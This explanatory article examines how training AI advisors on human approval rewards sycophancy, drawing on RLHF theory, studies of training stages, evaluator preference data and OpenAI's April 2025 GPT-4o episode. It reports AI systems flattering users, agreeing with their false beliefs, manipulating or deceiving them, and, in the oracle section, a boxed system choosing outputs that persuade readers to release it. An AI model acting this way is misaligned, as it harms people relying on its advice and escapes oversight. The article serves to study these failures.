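# AI advisors trained on human approval: optimizing the operator's reaction instead of the outcome

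## The advisor, the operator and the rating

An AI advisor is an AI system that acts only by giving answers or recommendations. A person, called the operator, asks it a question and then decides whether to carry out the answer. Chat assistants act as advisors when someone asks them which contract to sign or whether to change jobs. Developers train these assistants partly on human approval, which can be a thumbs-up, a preference between two answers, or a user's acceptance of a suggestion. The answer people approve of is very often also the one that gets them what they asked for, but when the two differ, training on approval favours the first. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

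An engineer who has to replace the pumps in a factory asks an advisor which supplier to buy from. That question is the request, and its meaning stays fixed once it is asked. The advisor recommends a supplier and gives reasons. The engineer either accepts the advice and places the order, or rejects it and buys nothing. Over the following months the pumps run or break down. At some point an evaluator rates the answer, and the developer uses the rating to adjust the advisor, so the next operator gets a slightly different one. The evaluator may be the engineer, a paid rater who will never see the factory, or another AI model standing in for either of them. The evaluator may also rate the answer before the pumps have run, in which case the rating cannot depend on how well they work.

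### Why an answer-only system looked safer

Writers on AI risk first proposed AI advisors, which they called oracles, as a safety measure. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2005 mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI* that a wise person could ask an oracle questions whose answers would make later steps safer. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that transforms the world directly. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the proposal at length. It started from the concern that a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed. If nobody knows how to get the goals right, people can at least restrict the system to answering questions.

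The idea still has defenders. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own. It would explain data, answer questions, help human researchers, and serve as a guardrail against AI agents that other people build anyway.

An AI oracle confined to a box can still be dangerous because people read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows this with a model in which the box is perfect, so the oracle can influence the outside world only through its output. The oracle chooses among many possible outputs, at least one of which would lead its readers to release it, and release brings the highest reward. An oracle intelligent enough to find that output will choose it. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst, including an oracle of unlimited intelligence that tries to escape, reasoning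 that a design that is safe under those assumptions is also safe under milder ones.

An ordinary advisor can affect the world without wanting to escape. When the engineer follows its recommendation to buy pumps, money and machinery move. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that even a text-only system has indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. Honest forecasts have effects too. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy market in which public predictions partly confirm themselves. In it, a company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earns 7.8 after the oracle predicts 6. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats this effect, known as performativity, as a basic problem with the idea of oracle predictions.

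Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, puts the matter in one line of probability. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, let T₀ describe what happens when the person acts as they would have anyway, and let D describe what happens when they act as the message directs. The next state of the world then follows the mixture

(1 − ε) T₀ + ε D.

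At ε = 0, the advisor has no effect on what the operator does. At ε = 1, the operator always follows the advice, so the advisor is in effect an agent acting through a human. Most real advisors fall somewhere between. Oberman's model leaves out a common response, in which someone uses the advice to form a different plan. For example, a driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. The model also applies the same ε to every message in a given round. That simplification doesn't work for the pumps, because the engineer's chance of accepting depends a good deal on what the advisor recommends and how it argues.

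The operator's freedom to reject an answer is therefore a safeguard, but it depends on the operator's ability to tell which answers deserve rejection. Training on approval rewards the advisor for answers the operator accepts, whether or not the operator should accept them.

### How an assistant is trained

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about pumps and suppliers, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it completes text and does not follow instructions. Given the engineer's question, it might well continue with a similar question, as though extending a forum page.

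Developers next fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses. They train it to predict those responses word by word, with the same method as in pre-training, so it learns by imitation what a helpful answer looks like.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for collecting and using ratings. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same question, and people rank or compare them. The developer uses thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores an answer by predicting how much evaluators would like it. The network is faster and less expensive than human evaluators. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works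 well enough to have become standard. Evaluators preferred the responses of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to those of much larger base models.

Some developers let an AI judge make the comparisons, which is cheaper but can pass on the judge's biases. A method called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Companies usually repeat the stages, collecting more preferences and updating the reward model.

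For some tasks, a program can determine the reward without relying on anyone's opinion, by running code against tests or comparing the answer to a sum with the known result. Bengio and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verma (2026) says in *What Broke & Why* that fine-tuning on examples teaches a model form, preference training teaches it taste using a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach it judgment using a program. A learned judge scores most advice about pumps, because no program can check on the day of the answer whether a pump will still be running next year.

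Commercial assistants are trained on a mix of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. In an April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The developer chooses how much weight each signal gets, and users never see that choice. The weights shape the behaviour that training produces, so the pressure on an assistant to please its users may be strong or weak.

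The widely used code editor Cursor suggests edits as a programmer types, and its suggestion model is rewarded when the programmer accepts one by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when it estimates that chance at 25% or more. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Acceptance is a sensible target for small edits because a programmer can usually see at once whether the next line is the one they meant to write, whereas an engineer choosing pumps can't immediately see how the choice will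 turn out.

### Outcome, rating and prediction

Training on approval involves three quantities that people often merge when they call an answer "good". The outcome value of an answer is how well the result of carrying it out serves the request. The human rating is an evaluator's judgment of the answer. The predicted rating is the reward model's estimate of the rating an evaluator would give, and it is the only one of the three that standard RLHF raises directly.

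Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, make a similar division and quantify it. One of their tasks was to write programs. A program counted as truly correct if it passed a full set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks, with an average of 34 per problem. Human evaluators had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot study they wrote about 2.4 simple tests each. For training, Wen and colleagues used an inexpensive simulation of those evaluators that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. The simulation correlated with the human judgments at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different humans' judgments. True correctness correlated with the human judgments at only 0.49. The simulation therefore modelled the evaluators well, including their habit of checking the easy cases.

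The reward model may mispredict the evaluators' ratings, and training may then produce answers that score highly but look absurd to any person who reads them. This error is less serious because, as Wen and colleagues point out, people can reject an output they recognise as bad. The more serious error occurs when the evaluators themselves give high ratings to answers that lead to bad outcomes, because then nobody objects. Predicting the ratings better does not help, since even a perfect reward model would reproduce the evaluators' mistakes.

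Ratings also differ in how well they reflect the outcome. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Cursor's coding agent on user responses. They judge the result partly by whether an edit persists in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. An edit that persists has passed at least some test in use, but the absence of a complaint may only mean that nobody has noticed the fault. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished piece of work.

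For some requests, the outcome value is hard to state. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) looks at people who ask language models whether to leave a relationship or change careers. These questions have no agreed right answer, and much depends on the person's own values. Pumps are an easier case because the engineer would agree afterwards about whether they had worked.

### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

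An advisor can raise its ratings without improving outcomes in several ways, and the terms for them overlap. Sycophancy means endorsing or praising what the user believes, wants or has done when the facts call for correction. If the engineer's favourite supplier is the best one, the advisor is right to agree, and this is not sycophancy.

Researchers do not use the word "sycophancy" consistently. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it, from giving the model a user with a stated background to asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. They object that the word implies an insincere attempt to win favour, though none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. They suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that do not include people. Their objection to the word is fair, but an engineer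 who buys bad pumps is harmed whether or not the advisor was sincere. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has used a more practical test, which Simon Willison reproduces in a blog post: whether the assistant pushes back, holds its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit and speaks frankly.

Persuasion is much broader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. One form of manipulation is deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs.

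On this account, influence is manipulative because of how it works, regardless of the result. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, but it does outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. An advisor that flattered the engineer into buying excellent pumps would do only process harm. Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation as deliberate, which is hard to apply to a model whose habits come from reward. In their experiments they count manipulative cues in the model's messages, which they can do without deciding what the model intends.

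### Four answers about pumps

We can assign invented values to the engineer's choice. Supplier N is the engineer's favourite, but its pumps fail, so buying them has an outcome value of −6. Supplier S is unfamiliar but reliable, and buying its pumps has a value of +10. If the engineer rejects the advice, they buy nothing, which has a value of 0. The advisor can recommend S plainly or with a good argument built on accurate evidence, and it can recommend N plainly or with flattery about the engineer's judgment. Because rejection has a value of 0, the expected outcome of a recommendation is the chance that the engineer accepts it multiplied by the value of the pumps. The pattern does not depend on the exact size of these figures.

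| Answer | Chance of acceptance | Value if bought | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain S | 0.50 | +10 | 5.0 |
| Well-argued S | 0.80 | +10 | 8.0 |
| Plain N | 0.90 | −6 | −5.4 |
| Flattering N | 0.95 | −6 | −5.7 |

Flattering N is the most likely to be accepted but has the worst expected outcome. Well-argued S has the best expected outcome, and plain S is the least likely to be accepted. Cursor's simplified reward would give the same ranking as acceptance, because it only subtracts 0.25 from each chance of acceptance and doesn't include the value of the pumps. Flattering N would earn 0.70 and well-argued S 0.55.

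Nearly all the damage comes from which supplier the advisor recommends, not from persuasion itself. The good argument for S raises the expected outcome from 5 to 8, because the engineer would otherwise turn down a sound recommendation half the time. Flattery lowers the expected outcome for N by only 0.3, because the engineer was already very likely to buy. A rule that allowed only plain answers would therefore lower the expected outcome for S by 3 points and raise it for N by 0.3, and an advisor trained on acceptance would still recommend N.

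The same training signal, acceptance, would reward the advisor for recommending the better pumps if the engineer knew more. Suppose the engineer had seen N's failure records, and the chance of accepting either recommendation of N had fallen below 0.8. The well-argued recommendation of S would then lead both rankings.

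## How human ratings become the advisor's target

An engineer who wrongly trusts supplier N will tend to approve of an advisor that recommends N. That approval helps train a reward model, and the advisor's later answers change as it is trained to score well on that model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed both steps mathematically and derived the exact condition under which training makes an advisor more sycophantic.

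### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose the engineer remarks in the question that N's pumps are reliable, which is false. Some of the advisor's possible answers agree, and others correct the mistake. To turn evaluators' choices between these answers into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer y a reward r(y) and assumes that an evaluator prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

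1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher wins about 73%, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins about 88%. The developer fits the rewards so that these probabilities match the evaluators' choices as closely as possible. If evaluators pick agreement over correction 73 times out of 100, agreement's reward is therefore about 1 higher.

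The truth about the pumps affects this calculation only if it influences which answer evaluators choose. Evaluators may pick the answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. Evaluators may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. ChatGPT users do this when they click thumbs-up.

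Agreement can win most comparisons with correction and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of correction, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns a 99% loss rate a reward gap large enough to outweigh the nine narrow wins.

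### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Shapira and colleagues write the next step, raising the reward with a penalty for drift, as choosing the distribution of answers π that maximizes

(average reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the model at the start of this step, usually the fine-tuned assistant. Shapira and colleagues call it the base policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far π has moved from π₀. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave. A larger β strengthens optimisation by reducing the penalty for moving away from π₀.

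The best possible π has a simple form,

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training, in other words, multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the engineer's false belief and 70% correct it. Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0. At β = 1, every agreeing answer has a weight of about 2.72 and every correction a weight of 1, so the new share of agreement is

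(0.30 × 2.72) / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70) ≈ 0.54.

At β = 2, the weight on agreement is 7.39 and the share reaches 76%. The evaluators' preferences are the same in both cases, and the developer has only optimized harder to satisfy them.

The final share of answers that agree with the false belief depends as much on the starting share as on the optimization pressure, β. If only 2% of the starting answers agree, the same reward raises the share to about 5% at β = 1 and 13% at β = 2. Reaching 75% takes a β of about 5.

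Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show,

change in frequency = Cov(behaviour, exp(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. The behaviour grows exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average weight than the answers that don't. If p is the behaviour's starting frequency, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between those two average weights. In the 30% example at β = 1, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52 ≈ 0.24, which takes 30% to 54%. At a starting frequency of 2%, p(1 − p) is only about 0.02, so training has very little to amplify. The theorem applies equally to long answers, polite answers and accurate ones, and it holds whether or not the advisor in any sense wants approval.

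Because the weights are exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can largely determine which kind of answer becomes more common when β is large. Suppose agreement still earns 1, but one correction in twenty is so well argued that it earns 3, while the others earn 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 1 its share rises from 30% to 37%. At β = 2 it falls to 13%, because the excellent corrections now each have a weight of about 403. If the rare high scorers were flattering answers, flattery would benefit in the same way. A developer who compares only average rewards can therefore be wrong about whether strong optimization will make agreement more or less common.

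A reward model can also shape answers without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers from the model, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for this case, in which an answer's weight depends on its rank among the model's possible answers. If every answer that agreed with the user outscored every correction, the user would see agreement whenever at least one of the N answers agreed. If the model agrees 30% of the time before selection and N = 4, that happens 76% of the time.

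### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong guess or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

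Agreement received a higher average reward than truthful correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Correction scored higher on most prompts, but training could still make an advisor more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the figure. The two groups of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging or confident style would then appear to favour agreement.

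In their second experiment, Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N selection to each group. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common where agreement had scored higher and less common where correction had. This matches the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. They also compared a fine-tuned model with a version further trained by reinforcement learning and found the second more sycophantic. This comparison covers only one pair of models and cannot isolate the reward's tilt as the cause.

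### A penalty on agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, the developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. It is

λ = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections),

or zero if that number is negative. In the 30% example, the ratio of weights is exp(β), so λ is 1 at any β. Subtracting 1 from the reward for agreement leaves both kinds of answer with a reward of 0, and the share of agreement goes back to 30%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. Shapira and colleagues prove this but did not train a model with the penalty.

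The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, and people often agree by implication or by what they leave out. Suppose the detector catches 80% of agreeing answers, so that 6% of all the starting model's answers agree undetected. Those answers keep their full reward. At β = 2 they grow from 6% to 32% of the advisor's answers, and total agreement reaches 49% instead of 30%. A better detector delays this shift toward undetected agreement, but as long as it misses some agreeing answers, stronger training will favour them.

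The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false, since a penalty on all agreement would discourage the advisor from confirming true ones. For trivia questions, the developer can check beliefs against an answer key. But anyone who could reliably label the engineer's belief about the pumps as true or false would already have the answer the engineer is asking for.

Even a perfect penalty only restores the starting level, so it leaves in place whatever sycophancy the model had before preference training began.

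### How much sycophancy comes before the ratings

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured that earlier sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They studied three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and gave each copy three tests. The first measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when it faces rebuttals, some with invented citations. The second measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third measures how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise when asked for personal advice.

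| Test | Model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Preference-tuned | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoned answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoned answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shared opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shared opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Shared opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
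| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic. In every row, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's score. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on personal advice. On open-ended questions, the pre-trained models emotionally validated the user in 37–47% of their coherent answers and the fine-tuned models in 65–84%, compared with 19% for people answering the same questions.

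OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that is supposed to avoid opinion. This was one of the largest rises after fine-tuning. In the same stage, its abandoned answers rose 4.1 points and its score on personal advice fell slightly. Yang and colleagues do not explain the rise in agreement, but it is hard to attribute directly to anyone's ratings.

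These results count against the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy, but they do not rule out human approval as a cause. Yang and colleagues point out that other language models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data. A model that learns to imitate them could pick up sycophancy that ratings had produced in them. Nobody outside the companies that built those models can trace this, because the full training recipes are secret.

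Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data by measuring how strongly each example activated an internal pattern associated with it. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This comparison of volume is of limited use because preference tuning trains on the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one, so a small but consistent difference can matter more than a high average. In all three model families, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones.

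### When preference tuning does make a model give in

A different test found a much larger effect in one of the same models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3's answers to factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. The fine-tuned model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% of the time after it.

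The result probably differs from Yang and colleagues' because the two studies put different kinds of pressure on the model. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that proposed a particular wrong answer, sometimes with made-up evidence, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to them about 60% of the time. For their main results, Blank and colleagues used challenges that offered no alternative answer, so the rate had more room to rise.

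Human ratings did not cause this rise either. The developers of OLMo 3 made about half of its preference pairs by treating an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged nearly all the rest. Almost none of the pairs show a user challenging a fact. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time, so the data appear to favor correcting people.

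Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and a model trained to favour the larger model's answers learns to give in as well as to write better answers. When they trained only on pairs from these two models, the rate of giving in reached 35%. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples did not help, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole set.

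This is consistent with the covariance theorem, since preference tuning on these pairs in effect rewards answers that resemble Qwen3-32B's, and Qwen3-32B itself gives in. It does not fit the usual explanation, in which evaluators reward agreement and the model learns to agree. A GPT judge chose Tülu 3's preference data, and tuning on it slightly reduced the rate of giving in. So for at least two of the three families that Yang and colleagues studied, preference tuning used machine preferences, and the effect of human ratings remains untested.

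In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why studies disagree about where sycophancy begins. They tested 13 models from five lineages and found two behaviours with separate origins. Pre-trained models already shift toward an answer suggested in the question, and shift further when the suggestion comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up an answer after the user objects is mostly absent before fine-tuning and present in every model after it. Later training stages have no consistent effect on this second behaviour. Preference tuning reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. A study that measures only the first behaviour will therefore trace sycophancy to an earlier stage than a study that measures only the second.

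Yao and colleagues also distinguish how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after the first stage makes models hold their answers much more firmly, so they may change fewer answers even though a suggestion moves them just as far. A model can therefore seem less sycophantic when it has only become more confident, including in its mistakes.

### What human evaluators actually choose

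In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable each answer was in three datasets of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, HH-RLHF contains choices by paid crowdworkers, and Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries. The researchers count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

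People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was right, such as on true factual claims.

The averages hide large differences between the collections when the user was wrong. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so this contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate their own conversations. But it is a weak test of that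 conjecture, because the collections also differ in their questions, instructions and participants.

A weak preference can still have a large effect if a developer optimizes for it strongly enough. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of roughly 0.35. If that gap applied to false beliefs, an advisor that initially agreed with them 30% of the time would agree 38% of the time at β = 1 and 72% at β = 5. With Community Alignment's gap of about 0.10, it would agree only 41% of the time at β = 5. These are rough conversions, because the answers differed in quality as well as agreeableness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three collections, so they did not measure how much of the preference a trained model would show.

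They did train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human evaluators. The judge followed scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Another model had written those rules without any mention of sycophancy, but some of them rewarded it anyway. The rule for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

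For each of 20 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared training that emphasized the value with training that suppressed it. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with emphasis and 36.9% with suppression, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. It was higher with emphasis for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is small, however, given that they picked these values for their likelihood of producing sycophancy. When they picked values at random, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others.

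### Agreement that depends on the user's profile

The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured involved no training. They placed a one-paragraph profile that matched the user directly before the question, much as many assistants insert stored facts about a user before each new question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

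A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the extra text alone does not account for the rise. The user's own profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the question. Its effect was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) and medium-stakes claims (6.94 points).

The experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that an advisor can give the engineer worse advice about N after reading a description of the engineer, without any change in its training. They used invented users and questions designed to provoke agreement, so their figures are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. The 6.97 and 2.95 figures come from experiments with different models and interventions, so comparing them can't show that profiles matter more than training. Training may also have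 made the models responsive to profiles.

### What survives of the simple account

The simple account is that people like agreement, so training on their ratings makes advisors sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues proved a conditional version of the second half. If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, and the starting model sometimes agrees with them, then optimizing that reward will increase such agreement. The proof does not depend on why the reward favours agreement.

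Evaluators' preference for agreement is weak on average, varies with the evaluator and what they are rating, and often reflects a preference for correct answers. Public reward models score agreeing answers higher on a substantial minority of questions. Much sycophancy is present before preference tuning starts, and some can come from imitating other models or from the user's profile. Human ratings are one of several sources of sycophancy, and optimization can amplify a bias toward agreement from any of them.

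Better ratings would not remove habits that an advisor acquired in fine-tuning, and cleaner fine-tuning data would not help for long if the developer then optimized hard against a reward that favours agreement. The evidence on training stages comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to how much commercial developers' own human feedback contributes. That contribution depends on how much weight they give the feedback.

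### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI changed that weight when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the assistant had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI later wrote that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

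Besides adding a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the update changed the model's memory and gave it more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the clicks had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

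The formula for reweighting answers shows how a new signal can do this while the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores correction 1 higher than agreement, and the clicks score agreement 2 higher than correction. If the clicks have a quarter of the total weight, correction leads by 0.25. At β = 2, an advisor that began with 30% agreement would end with 21%. If the clicks have half the weight, agreement leads by 0.5 and its share rises to 54%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a signal that a developer finds harmless at one weight can increase agreement at another.

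OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. The model did well on the company's standard behaviour evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. This trial measured the same sort of approval that the update had just added to the reward, so an assistant that had learned to please people was likely to pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

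By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. This removed the whole update, not only the new reward signal, so the episode cannot show how much of the change in behavior came from the clicks.

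OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. In its first post, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but users who judge advice later have had more time to find out whether it was good.

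## Why ratings misjudge advice

People who rate advice on the day they receive it are rating how well they expect it to work, and much of that expectation comes from the advisor. Even a sincere and careful engineer will therefore give bad advice about pumps a high rating if the advisor made it sound good. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that RLHF usually collects feedback at the time of the interaction, which can mislead developers when the consequences come later.

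Even if the engineer waits for the consequences before rating the advice, they still see only part of what the advisor did. If the advisor read a report on N's breakdowns but didn't mention it, the engineer can't mark the advisor down for the omission.

### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the timing problem. A person talks to an advisor and then acts. Let s be the true state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the person doesn't know, such as how well N builds its pumps. Let z be the person's state of mind at that moment, including any beliefs the advisor has given them. EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what follows. The person acts on z, the results depend on that action and on s, and the benefits are added up, with later ones counting for less.

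The foresight value is the utility that the person expects:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z).

Here b is the person's own belief about the world. The hindsight value replaces that belief with the prediction of a world model, which is a separate model of how things turn out:

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w).

The world model's information, w, leaves out the conversation. Advice changes z, which rightly appears in both formulas because advice is supposed to affect what people do. But in the foresight value alone, z also determines the kind of world the person expects to act in, so an advisor can raise that value by making the world look better than it is.

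As before, reliable pumps are worth +10 and failing ones −6. If the engineer plans to buy from N and thinks its pumps are reliable with probability q, the foresight value is 10q − 6(1 − q), or 16q − 6. Flattery that raises q from 0.6 to 0.9 raises this value from 3.6 to 8.4. If a world model correctly predicts that N's pumps will fail, it values the purchase at −6 in both cases. Flattery can still make the engineer more likely to buy, but that only lowers the hindsight value.

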